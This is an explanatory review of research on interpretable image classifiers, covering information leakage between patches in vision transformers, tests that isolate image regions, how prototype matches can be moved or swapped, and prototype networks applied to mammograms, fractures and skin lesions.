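A convolutional backbone needs many layers to carry information across an image, but a vision transformer can do it in one step. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams test how much interpretable image classifiers depend on information shared between regions. They make each classifier process every region of its explanation separately, so information can't pass between them. ProtoViT, the prototype network with movable parts, fell from 82.5% to 0.7% accuracy on bird photographs.

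### How a wing's vector can come to describe the head

A vision transformer passes the feature vectors of the image's squares through a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention compares every vector with all the others and updates it:

new vector of square i = old vector of square i + Σj a_ij · v_j

Here v_j is the information that square j passes on, and a_ij is the weight that square i gives it. The weights for each square add up to 1. The block then transforms each vector separately.

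Suppose an image had only two squares, a head and a wing, and each block replaced a square's vector with a mix of 80% its own vector and 20% the other's. After one block, 20% of the wing's vector would come from the head. After two blocks it would be 32%, and after 12, the number of blocks in the common backbone ViT-B, almost half. Real networks mix less evenly, but Abnar and Zuidema (2020) make the same general point in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*: information from different inputs becomes more mixed with every layer. If a prototype matches the wing's vector, the display marks the wing, even if the match depends on the colour of the head.

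In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in the largest version of DINOv2, a backbone trained without labels. About 2% of the squares, mostly in plain areas of background, had unusually large vectors. A simple classifier that saw only one of these vectors named the correct bird species 84.9% of the time, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary square's vector. The class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image, reached 91.3%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network uses uninformative squares to store information about the whole image. Adding a few spare vectors, called registers, removed the outliers, but registers don't stop the ordinary mixing between squares.

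A square's vector may not describe its own square best. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied the final classifiers of many networks to the vectors of individual squares. The object's squares scored higher for the correct class than the background's in 98.4% of images in one standard ViT-B classifier, but in only 2.0% in a version of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. The researchers also proved that a simple one-layer transformer can implement the same optimal rule with either pattern, so high accuracy doesn't show which pattern a network has learned. A prototype network trains the squares' vectors more directly, so these percentages may not apply to it.

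### Predicting wing colour from the head

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured leakage between parts of the same object. Metonymy here means that one part comes to stand for the whole. They outlined the parts of each bird with PDiscoFormer, a classifier that learns to divide a bird into parts without labelled examples of the parts, and averaged the vectors of the squares in each part. They then trained simple classifiers to predict attributes, such as wing colour, from a single part's vector.

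If the vectors were local, the wing should predict wing attributes much better than the head does. With a backbone called DINOv3, the correct part's advantage on birds was only 0.019 in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1. The advantage could be small even without leakage, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. The team therefore repeated the test with attention restricted to the squares within each part, and the advantage rose to 0.070. On photographs of faces, where a smile is little help in predicting a hat, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. The advantage increased on both datasets for all seven backbones that the team could test both ways.

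On chest X-rays, the most predictive part overlapped the radiologists' marked area in 53% of cases with ordinary attention and 62% with restricted attention. Any overlap counted, so even 62% is modest.

Restricting attention also reduced accuracy and speed. In a two-stage version of the team's classifier, predictions from isolated parts were 0.5 points worse than the ordinary version's on bird attributes and 8.5 points worse on faces, and the two-stage version ran at less than half the speed. Adding the scores from the unrestricted first stage made it more accurate than the ordinary version on birds, faces and X-rays. Aniraj and colleagues argue that users therefore don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the first stage's scores contain leakage, so the combined prediction no longer depends only on isolated parts.

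### Processing each region alone

Tomczyk and colleagues ask how much whole classifiers depend on leakage. For a prototype network, the regions are the places where prototypes match, and for PDiscoFormer they are the discovered parts. The isolation test has two stages:

1. Pass each region's squares through the trained backbone with all other squares absent, and measure accuracy with the original weights.
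2. Retrain the last blocks and the final classifier under the same restriction, and measure accuracy again.

The researchers also tested a classifier from *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023), which already encodes groups of squares separately and adds their scores. The table gives accuracy on the CUB bird photographs, where guessing would score 0.5%.

| Classifier | Backbone | Original (%) | Isolated (%) | Retrained (%) |
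|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| ProtoPFormer | CaiT-XXS | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Sum-of-Parts | ViT-B | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

ProtoViT's collapse probably has two causes besides leakage in general. The first is its tiny regions, with at most four squares per prototype. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts from their own design, accuracy on the birds reached 44.8%, still far below 82.5%.

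ProtoViT also subtracts the class token from every square's vector before comparing it with a prototype. When a region is shown in isolation, the class token summarises only that region, so the subtraction produces a different vector from the one the prototypes learned to match. In an earlier test by Ma and colleagues, who designed ProtoViT, removing the class token lowered accuracy by about one point but made the matches move less when pixels elsewhere changed. They attribute the larger movement with the token to the global information it carries.

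Ma and colleagues had also tested ProtoViT on Sacha and colleagues' benchmark, which alters the pixels outside a highlighted box. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, less than for any convolutional network in that benchmark. The two results are compatible because the benchmark alters the rest of the bird but leaves it in the image, whereas isolation removes it. A vector that summarises the whole bird could be little affected by small changes to the pixels and still be useless when the rest of the bird is missing.

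### Are isolated regions a fair test?

A classifier trained on whole photographs has never seen a wing alone, so its accuracy could fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if it normally relies on the wing's own pixels for evidence about the wing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the necessary information.

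Missing squares affect vision transformers less. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) dropped squares from the input, as the isolation test does, instead of painting them black. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same even when large parts of the image were gone, and retraining it on incomplete images changed little. But the images in that study usually kept squares from many parts of the scene. A single wing is a more unusual input, and a prototype layer trained on mixed vectors may be more sensitive to it than an ordinary classifier.

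PDiscoFormer lost 32.9 points in isolation but regained 29.2 after retraining, so its design depends on leakage much less than the first drop suggests. Retraining helped the prototype networks much less. ProtoPNet regained only 11.7 of the 40.3 points it lost, and ProtoViT 14.7 of 81.8.

Hooker and colleagues point out that retraining produces a different model. PDiscoFormer's 85.1% shows that isolated parts contain enough information to recognise most of the birds, but the original model may still have relied on leakage. A low score after retraining is also inconclusive, because the early blocks stayed fixed and a longer or different training run might recover more accuracy.

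Some of the competing classifiers also seem to have been poorly trained. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% originally and 84.7% after retraining in isolation. Isolation removes information, so it should not improve a well-trained classifier by 34 points. ProtoViT's original 82.5% on birds is also below the 85.8% that Ma and colleagues reported with the same type of backbone.

A retrained classifier can learn from the outline of a region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the object's position determines the class. If a method covers the object, the position of the covered area reveals the class. PDiscoFormer draws its outlines with a network that processes the whole bird, so the shape of a "wing" region may carry information from outside that region. Accuracy after retraining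 may therefore be slightly too high.

### What remains after a part disappears

Tomczyk and colleagues also tested the original classifiers on 200 bird photographs by covering parts with the image's mean colour, a blurred copy or random noise. They used two measures to compare the evidence that a classifier attributes to each part before and after the covering.

Cross-part conflation measures how much a part's evidence changes when the rest of the image is covered. Suppose a classifier gives the head 5 points and the wing 3. If the head alone gets 4 and the wing alone gets 1, the changes total 3 points, or 37.5% of the original 8. Retained evidence measures how much credit a part keeps when its own pixels are covered. If the covered head still gets 4 points and the covered wing 2, the parts keep 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

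| Classifier (mean colour) | Cross-part conflation (%) | Retained evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 1.7 | 11.6 |

Across all three kinds of covering, the part- and prototype-based classifiers retained 62% to 108% of the evidence. A figure above 100% means that the credit grew after the part was covered. Unfamiliar inputs could easily destroy a match, but they are a less convincing explanation for why a classifier still credits a wing that is no longer visible.

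Even so, the evidence retained without a part does not measure how much came from other parts. ProtoViT kept 82.5% of a part's evidence without the part, but covering everything else changed the evidence by only 9.8%. That change should have been far larger if most of the evidence had come only from elsewhere. Either the part and its surroundings can each produce nearly the full score, or almost any image gets a high score.

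The clearest evidence that attention is responsible comes from Tomczyk and colleagues, who compared two versions of their own classifier. When they covered a part with the mean colour, the version with full attention retained 86.0% of the evidence, and the version with isolated parts retained 5.9%. That 5.9% can only come from the covered squares themselves.

### IsoPartFormer

Their classifier, IsoPartFormer, keeps the parts separate during training and use. It first separates the object from the background, then divides the object into six parts without labelled examples of parts. The backbone then processes each part alone. Some evidence may depend on two parts together, so the classifier also forms all 15 pairs. For each pair, it combines the two parts' vectors just before the last few blocks, where attention can pass between those two parts only.

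Every species has a prototype for each part and each pair. The score for species c is

score = Σk s · w_k · (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + Σuv (s′/15) · (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

Here f_k is the vector of part k, P_ck is the species' prototype for that part, and w_k is the share of the bird's area that the part covers. The second sum does the same for each pair of parts u and v, with pair prototypes Q. The scales s and s′ are learned numbers. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match contributes 0 and a weaker match lowers the score.

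For example, suppose s is 20 and the head covers 30% of the bird. If the head has a similarity of 0.9 to the barn swallow's prototype, it contributes 20 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.6 to that species' score. If its similarity to the cliff swallow's prototype is 0.7, it contributes −1.8 to the cliff swallow's score. The head puts the barn swallow 1.2 points ahead of the cliff swallow. The display compares each term for the predicted species with the average of that term for the next three species. These differences add up exactly to the predicted species' lead over the average score of those three.

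IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for the version with full attention. Across birds, cars and aircraft, with two backbone sizes, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. The older designs lost much more, but the comparison favours IsoPartFormer because its main version uses a larger backbone, the 40-block ViT-g. PDiscoFormer used the 12-block ViT-B, and the three prototype networks used the still smaller CaiT-XXS.

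With ViT-B, IsoPartFormer still reached 90.7% on birds, ahead of every competitor in the main comparison. But its average over 11 datasets was 93.0%, slightly below the 93.7% of an ordinary part-based classifier by Zhu and colleagues with a backbone of the same size. The larger backbone raised IsoPartFormer's average to 94.3%, so the paper's claim that isolation requires no loss of accuracy depends partly on using a larger backbone.

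Tomczyk and colleagues also checked whether the contributions in an explanation predict the effect of removing a part. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. IsoPartFormer scored 0.94. PDiscoFormer came next with 0.34, and ProtoViT scored 0.11. IsoPartFormer's high score is partly built into its design, since covering one part can change only that part's own term and the five pairs that include it. But users also need contributions to predict these effects. In a step-by-step comparison on the same backbone, isolating the parts raised a similar measure from 0.53 to 0.85.

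In another check, the researchers replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. The term for the new part predicted the donor species in most cases, while the terms for the other parts hardly changed.

The same team devised the isolation test and IsoPartFormer, a classifier that meets the test's main requirement by construction. Aniraj and colleagues independently obtained results that support the diagnosis of leakage, but they didn't test IsoPartFormer. The guarantee is also incomplete. The network that outlines the parts takes the whole image as input, so the outlines, and the weight w_k that depends on them, can carry information between parts. The paper's pilot study with 33 people doesn't address this.

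### A sum of parts and pairs

IsoPartFormer has the same form as an explainable boosting machine with pairwise interactions. Its score depends only on the sum of six single terms and 15 pair terms. Using parts instead of pixels as the units makes this practical for images. You et al. prove that a sum with one term per feature can have unavoidable error, while a sum over groups of features can reach zero error. Within the head, for instance, the network can combine the eye, beak and crown in any way. It still cannot represent a pattern that depends on three separate parts at once.

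How credit divides between single and pair terms is as uncertain here as it is for a table of loan records. The network for the head and wing receives both parts in full, so its term can repeat what the head already contributes alone. Training encourages this because it rewards every term for identifying the species by itself. A large contribution from a pair therefore doesn't show that the two parts matter in combination. The purification of heat maps described earlier would separate the two effects, but it requires averaging over every value of a feature, which is impossible here because no one can list every way a head might look.

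For the same reason, IsoPartFormer has no shape functions that an expert could check and correct in advance. The head's term is a single number for one photograph. A reader can see that it added 1.2 points and can check the effect of removing it, but cannot tell from the explanation how the network would score a different head.

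## Does "looks like" mean the same to the network and to a person?

Even when a display marks the right patch, it doesn't show why the network found a match, so readers have to infer the reason. If they see two red heads, they assume that the network compared two red heads. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state this assumption as a testable claim: two image patches look similar to a ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a person.

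They argue that the explanations depend on this claim. Pointing at two similar parts works as an explanation between people because they see the likeness for roughly the same reasons. If the network scores two patches as similar for some other reason, a reader would have to interpret the feature vectors directly.

The claim fails if the network finds a strong match where a person sees no likeness, or a weak match where a person sees two nearly identical patches. Hoffmann and colleagues designed an experiment for each case, using ProtoPNets with three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19) and the same bird photographs as the original paper.

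### A bird's head on its stomach

The first experiment starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An optimiser then alters pixels in 40 small steps to increase

average similarity at a chosen wrong place − average similarity at the original place

Changing each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice, can make a head prototype match the wrong place, such as the stomach. In one example, the prototype matched the stomach after the change even more strongly than it had matched the head before.

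The network still named the right species in all the published examples, so checking accuracy would not have exposed the fault. The score does not depend on where a match occurs, so a head prototype that matches the stomach still counts toward the species.

Most of this evidence is selected pictures, but an appendix gives counts for two of the backbones. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, the researchers tried to move the five strongest matches to arbitrary other places. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. This definition of success is generous because moving one match is enough, and the new place could be right beside the old one, where a person might see nothing odd.

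Whole-image prototypes have a similar weakness. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) describes an altered handwritten 2 whose closest prototype in an earlier network was a 0.

### A clue that the explanation never shows

The second experiment uses JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces called artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed all the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, to 20% quality and left the other species' photographs unchanged. The table shows the percentage of test photographs that the networks classified correctly.

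| Backbone | Ordinary training and testing | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Half compressed in training, none in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

Compression made the task easier, probably because the network could use the artefacts to narrow the choice to half of the species. Accuracy fell sharply without them. The photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are the same in the last two columns, so the other 100 species account for the entire drop, and accuracy on them must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

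The strongest prototype for a compressed photograph matched a part of the bird that a person would also have picked, but its similarity score dropped sharply on the uncompressed version, which looks almost the same to a person. In the photographs that Hoffmann and colleagues examined in detail, the two versions generally had different top prototypes, so nearly identical pictures received different explanations.

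None of those explanations revealed that compression mattered. They showed a part of one bird next to a similar part of another, so a reader would have thought the network was matching plumage. A more accurate heat map wouldn't have helped, because the compression artefacts are in the same pixels as the feathers.

The problem is easy to reduce once someone suspects it. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks, giving each photograph a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was between 76.3% and 77.7%, close to that of ordinary training, and the similarities became more stable, though not completely so.

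### Aren't all deep networks fragile?

Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier, and compression is another known weakness. Defenders of prototype networks can therefore reply that the weaknesses found in the experiments are not specific to prototypes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) supports the view that the mismatch between networks and people is widespread. It describes a test with images that differ from a reference image but that a network treats as equivalent to it. People recognised such images less well when they came from a standard network than from one trained to resist small changes.

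Hoffmann and colleagues accept that both weaknesses were already known. But ProtoPNet, unlike an ordinary classifier, presents its internal similarities to users as reasons, so the weaknesses make its explanations fragile.

The noise experiment has limited practical importance, though, because an attacker who can alter the pixels would usually rather change the prediction than the explanation. In the same appendix, equally small changes aimed at the prediction reduced the accuracy of both networks to 0%.

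The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered in this way. It reduced the share of photographs whose match could be moved from 99.5% to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% for ResNet-34. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34, so ResNet-34 made about twice as many mistakes. Few users would accept this loss of accuracy for explanations that are still unreliable about a third of the time under attack.

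The compression result matters more because the problem can arise without an attacker. Training data often come from several sources, and one hospital, with its own scanner settings, may supply most of the cases of a disease. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that lighting, zoom and motion could also leave similar traces in images. A heat map could mark the word "portable" that the chest X-ray network relied on, but it has no particular area to mark for compression, which affects the whole picture. Far fewer people could spot the equivalent mistake in a scan than can see that a stomach isn't a head.

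### Matches under ordinary noise

These experiments show that the network and a person can disagree about what looks similar, but not how often they do in normal use. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, warn against judging prototypes by a few hand-picked pictures and measure them systematically instead. The bird photographs come with markers for 15 body parts. The researchers drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around a prototype's best match and listed the body parts inside it. They then added random noise to the photograph and made the list again.

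With ProtoPNet, the list stayed the same in only 54% to 60% of cases, depending on the backbone, even though nobody designed the noise to deceive the network. However, the measure is strict, because a shift of a few pixels counts as a change if it pushes one marker out of the box. The boxes also come from enlarged activation maps, which can point to the wrong place.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether each prototype matches the same body part across photographs of its species. A prototype passed if the same part lay inside its box in at least 80% of the test photographs. Between 15% and 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, compared with 47% to 63% of TesNet's. A prototype that shows a head in its training photograph may therefore match a wing or a belly in another.

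Part of the gap comes from the task. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. In ProtoPNet, every prototype's similarity can affect every species' score, so training discourages a match that a person would consider obvious. The researchers changed an improved version of ProtoPNet so that each species' score depended only on its own prototypes. With ResNet-34, the share of prototypes that kept to one body part rose from 52.9% to 67.5%, and accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.6%.

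In their comparison of three prototype networks, Schlinge and colleagues applied noise, blur, mild compression and small colour changes all at once. They concluded that ProtoPNet had mostly learned low-level traits such as general colour and shape. It was more sensitive to the changes when telling very different animals apart than when classifying birds or cars, perhaps because crude features are enough for the first, easier task. PIP-Net, which learns to assign two altered copies of a patch to the same prototype, was the most stable.

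A stable prototype can still be hard to understand. For all three networks, Schlinge and colleagues could often guess a prototype's meaning from one image, but the guess frequently didn't fit the closest training image. Their versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5% to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than the originals, so better training might produce clearer prototypes.

The most direct test would be to ask people how alike the patches look. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which introduces a prototype network, calls human judgments ideal but impractical at scale. It uses two automatic measures instead, LPIPS and DISTS. On these, the new network's prototypes scored on average 17% better than those of the best competitor. Both measures calculate similarity from another deep network's features, so they may share some of the weaknesses the test is supposed to find.

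### Recognising birds by parts of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) gave a bird classifier prototypes that show no birds. They first trained ProtoViT on birds in the usual way. Next, they ran photographs of cars through its backbone, found the car patch most similar to each prototype, and replaced the prototype with that patch's feature vectors. They then adjusted the final weights to suit the new prototypes. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species absent from the original data. The table shows accuracy on the bird photographs.

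| Backbone | Original prototypes (%) | Patches of other bird species (%) | Patches of cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT backbone, the network lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the car patches worked as well as patches of unfamiliar birds. The cars had a slight advantage because their collection is several times larger, which makes a close match more likely. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest model, lost 6.7 points, so it made about 43% more mistakes.

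Some of the new matches look almost reasonable. A black wing matched a black car door, the eye of a least auklet matched a headlight, and the blue parts of a lazuli bunting matched blue parts of cars. Baniecki and Biecek consider such plausible matches a danger because people who look for a likeness between two patches will usually find one, whether or not the network used it.

The swap works because a prototype enters the calculation only as a list of numbers. The picture beside it is there for the reader and doesn't affect the prediction. A car patch can therefore replace a wing if their numbers are roughly similar. Suppose, for illustration, that the original prototype has a similarity of 0.95 to the right species' wings and 0.40 to other wings, while its replacement has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30. The difference is smaller but still separates the species, and the adjusted weights can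 amplify it. Many such similarities can describe a patch well even if the stored vectors mean nothing to a person, much as distances to a few arbitrary landmarks can fix a position on a map.

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes make sense. Projecting them onto real image patches is no evidence either, because a real patch, such as one of a car door, can still make no sense as a prototype.

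The experiment doesn't show that a normally trained ProtoViT makes equally strange matches. Baniecki and Biecek needed full access to the model and had to search for suitable patches. When they simply supplied car photographs at the usual projection step, accuracy was only 69% to 77%. In normal training, each prototype comes from a photograph of its own species, which rules out cars. A user who saw the complete source photographs would notice the swap, although small patches could hide it. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks can at most be explained and are not interpretable in themselves. Their results support the weaker conclusion that the "this looks like that" format doesn't make a network interpretable.

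They also found that someone who tampers with a prototype network can keep the tampering out of its explanations.

### Colour, shape or texture

A patch showing a pelican's head could stand for white feathers, an orange beak or a long neck. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, find out by altering one property of the image at a time. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or contrast, bend the shapes with a wave-like distortion, or smooth away fine texture. They then measure how far the similarity falls at the same location:

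importance of a property = similarity before the change − similarity after it

If a match scores 4.0 on the original photograph and 1.5 after a change of hue, the importance of hue is 2.5 for that photograph. To measure how important hue is to the prototype in general, the method averages this difference over all the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well. Otherwise, the many photographs without the relevant part would make every property look unimportant. The researchers also tuned the five alterations so that each moved the feature vectors by the same average distance, since comparing a drastic change of hue with a slight change of shape would reveal little about their relative importance.

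Applying the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes revealed several that would mislead a reader. One showed webbed red feet, but hue mattered most and shape very little, and the closest matches from other species were birds with red feet of various shapes. Another seemed to represent a red eye, but hue had little importance, and its closest matches had light and dark stripes around the eye. Although four pelican prototypes look much alike, one relies mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

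No one knows the right answer for a given prototype, so the researchers could check the results only indirectly. They looked at the closest matches for the feet and the eye, which is sensible but covers only a few examples. They also report that the importance scores for training and test photographs didn't differ significantly, but the p-values they give are tiny, which in an ordinary test of this kind would indicate a difference. The properties also overlap, because smoothing away texture can blur a shape.

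This method explains a prototype post hoc, and it can detect only the five properties its designers thought to test, which don't include compression. Smoothing might remove some of the compression artefacts, but the method would then rate texture as important, and a reader would assume that meant the texture of the feathers.

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) scores colour separately from shape and texture, which partly shows why the network treats two image parts as alike. One branch receives only a grey version of the photograph. The other receives a small colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it can't recognise shapes. The network multiplies the two branches' scores at each location. If a head in the photograph scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, its combined score is 0.18, and the display can show that only the colour was a poor match.

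LucidPPN was less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%). On cars, the grey branch alone did as well as both branches together, as expected, since the same car model comes in many colours. On birds, colour added only 1.4 points. That figure may understate how much colour matters for recognising birds, because training rewards the grey branch for doing as much as possible by itself.

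Pach and colleagues tested how much networks depend on colour by randomly shifting the hues in the bird photographs while keeping the brightness the same. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% for PIP-Net, whose design doesn't limit its use of colour, and from 81.9% to 71.7% for LucidPPN. LucidPPN's grey branch was unaffected at 80.3%, but it still mixes shape with texture, so a high score for a head could come from the outline of the beak or the pattern of the feathers.

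## Prototype networks for mammograms, fractures and skin lesions

Medical images are harder for prototype networks than bird photographs. Datasets are often small, the signs of disease may cover a tiny part of the image, and traces of the equipment can partly reveal the diagnosis, as compression partly revealed the species in the JPEG experiment. Doctors can help by marking the relevant areas before training or by correcting the prototypes afterwards.

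### Judging the margin before the malignancy

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), including Rudin and Chaofan Chen, adapted ProtoPNet to masses in mammograms (breast X-rays). They started with an unmodified ProtoPNet. It did well on held-out images, but some of its prototypes for a suspicious kind of margin showed healthy tissue.

The margin is the edge of a mass. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has thin lines radiating from it, which suggests cancer. IAIA-BL scores the margin for each of these three types, then uses only those scores to estimate whether the mass is malignant.

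The data came from Duke University's hospitals and covered 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients. After the team excluded two other margin types, 516 images remained, 78 of them for testing. Radiologists had drawn a rectangle around every mass. On just 30 images, a radiologist also marked the exact places that revealed the type of margin. Training uses these markings in an extra term:

loss = ProtoPNet's loss + λ · marking cost

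If a prototype belongs to the same margin type as the image, the marking loss counts only its activation outside the marked area. For all other prototypes, it counts activation anywhere. For example, if a prototype for spiculated margins has an activation of 3 on the marked lines of a spiculated mass, 4 on healthy tissue and zero elsewhere, the loss is 4. On a circumscribed mass, the same two values would give a loss of √(3² + 4²) = 5, wherever they occurred. If an image has no detailed marking, the loss uses the area of the whole mass instead.

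Because a margin runs around the whole mass, IAIA-BL averages a prototype's best 5% of matches, or 9 of the 196 grid cells, instead of keeping only the best one. It starts with five prototypes for each margin type, and the team's removal of duplicates left 11 in total. A formula with three weights then gives the malignancy estimate:

log-odds of cancer = −1.55 − 0.16 · circumscribed − 0.10 · indistinct + 0.06 · spiculated

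A 10-point rise in the spiculated score raises the log-odds of malignancy by 0.6, and the same rise in the circumscribed score lowers them by 1.6. The team fitted this formula last, with the rest of the network frozen, so training on the cancer diagnoses could not change what the margin scores mean.

An explanation can also help a radiologist catch a mistake. IAIA-BL classified one spiculated mass as circumscribed, and its activation maps highlighted only a smooth stretch of the edge. A radiologist could see that the network had missed the spiculated part.

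### Do the prototypes fall on the mass?

Barnett and colleagues checked where the prototypes activate by measuring what share of the top 5% of pixels in each enlarged activation map fell inside the radiologist's marking. They call this share activation precision. For VGG-16, an ordinary network, they used two versions of Grad-CAM, a method for drawing saliency maps.

| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
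|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUROC for malignancy | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |
| Highlighted pixels on the mass | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Highlighted pixels on the relevant part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

IAIA-BL matched VGG-16 on margins. It scored slightly lower on malignancy, but with only 75 test images the difference could be due to chance. The comparison on margins may favour VGG-16, because the team picked the VGG-16 version that did best on the test images.

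The gain in activation precision is large, but the marking loss trains the network to improve almost exactly this measure. The loss and the measure also both rely on enlarged activation maps, which can show the wrong location for the evidence, so a deletion test would be a better check.

The network's margin labels agreed with the radiologist's more closely than radiologists in earlier studies agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the network scored 0.74 and the radiologists in those studies scored 0.48 to 0.65. But one radiologist labelled both the training and the test images, so the network may have partly learned that person's habits.

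The malignancy estimate alone would rarely change a decision. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so estimates of 5% and 95% lead to the same advice. Sparing a patient a biopsy would require a reliable estimate below 2%, and 75 images are far too few to show that such an estimate is reliable.

### PIP-Net: matching two views of an image

PIP-Net is designed to learn understandable prototypes without markings on the training images. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cartoons in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's training favors prototypes shared by images of the same class, so a network might learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. A medical label such as "abnormal" can also cover different things, such as a fracture, a metal plate and a diseased joint.

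PIP-Net therefore begins by learning prototypes without using the labels. The software makes two altered copies of each image that a person would still recognise as the same. At every location, the backbone produces one score per prototype, and these scores add up to 1. Training minimises

alignment cost = average over locations of −log(z · z′)

Here z and z′ are the lists of scores at the same location in the two copies. The product z · z′ multiplies the two scores for each prototype and adds up the results. If two prototypes have scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in one copy and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, the product is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the loss is 0.30. If the second copy's scores were 0.1 and 0.9, the loss would be 1.71. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 in both copies give a loss of 0.69, so training also favours assigning each location to a single prototype. Another term requires every prototype to appear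 somewhere in each batch of images. Without it, the network could assign everything to one prototype.

After this stage, the network learns to classify. A prototype's presence is its highest score anywhere in the image, and

class score = Σ presence × weight

No weight can be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. If a prototype for metal screws has a presence of 0.9 and a weight of 6 for "abnormal", it adds 5.4 points to that class's score. Training also pushes most weights to zero. In bird classification, the more accurate version of PIP-Net used 495 prototypes, but only about four contributed to the predicted species' score for a typical photograph. Unlike ProtoPNet, PIP-Net has no projection step, and the patches it shows for each prototype are examples that strongly activate it.

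Nauta and colleagues checked how often a prototype's ten best-matching patches showed the same part of a bird. The average was 92% for PIP-Net and 44% for ProtoPNet. With a ResNet backbone like ProtoPNet's, PIP-Net reached 63%, so more than half of the improvement depended on a newer backbone.

### Fractures and skin lesions

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) applied the network to skin lesions and three sets of bone X-rays. It correctly classified 94.0% of hip images, 82.1% of images in a mixed collection of bones and joints, and 77.3% of ankle images.

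PIP-Net classified 94.1% of skin lesions correctly, but calling every lesion benign would have been right 88.3% of the time. It recognised only 67% of the malignant lesions, while an ordinary network in earlier work had found at least 75%, with more false alarms. In cancer screening, many doctors would prefer extra false alarms to missed cancers.

With help from a trauma surgeon, the researchers judged that most, but not all, of the prototypes in the ankle and hip models lay in medically relevant places. One ankle prototype consistently marked breaks in the fibula, mostly of a type that surgeons call Weber B, even though the image labels gave only "fracture" or "no fracture". A few ankle prototypes responded to soft tissue at the top of the foot.

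The prototypes also revealed errors in the data. One responded to plaster casts and splints, which showed that the ankle collection mistakenly included follow-up images. Another detected metal in a hand X-ray mislabelled as normal.

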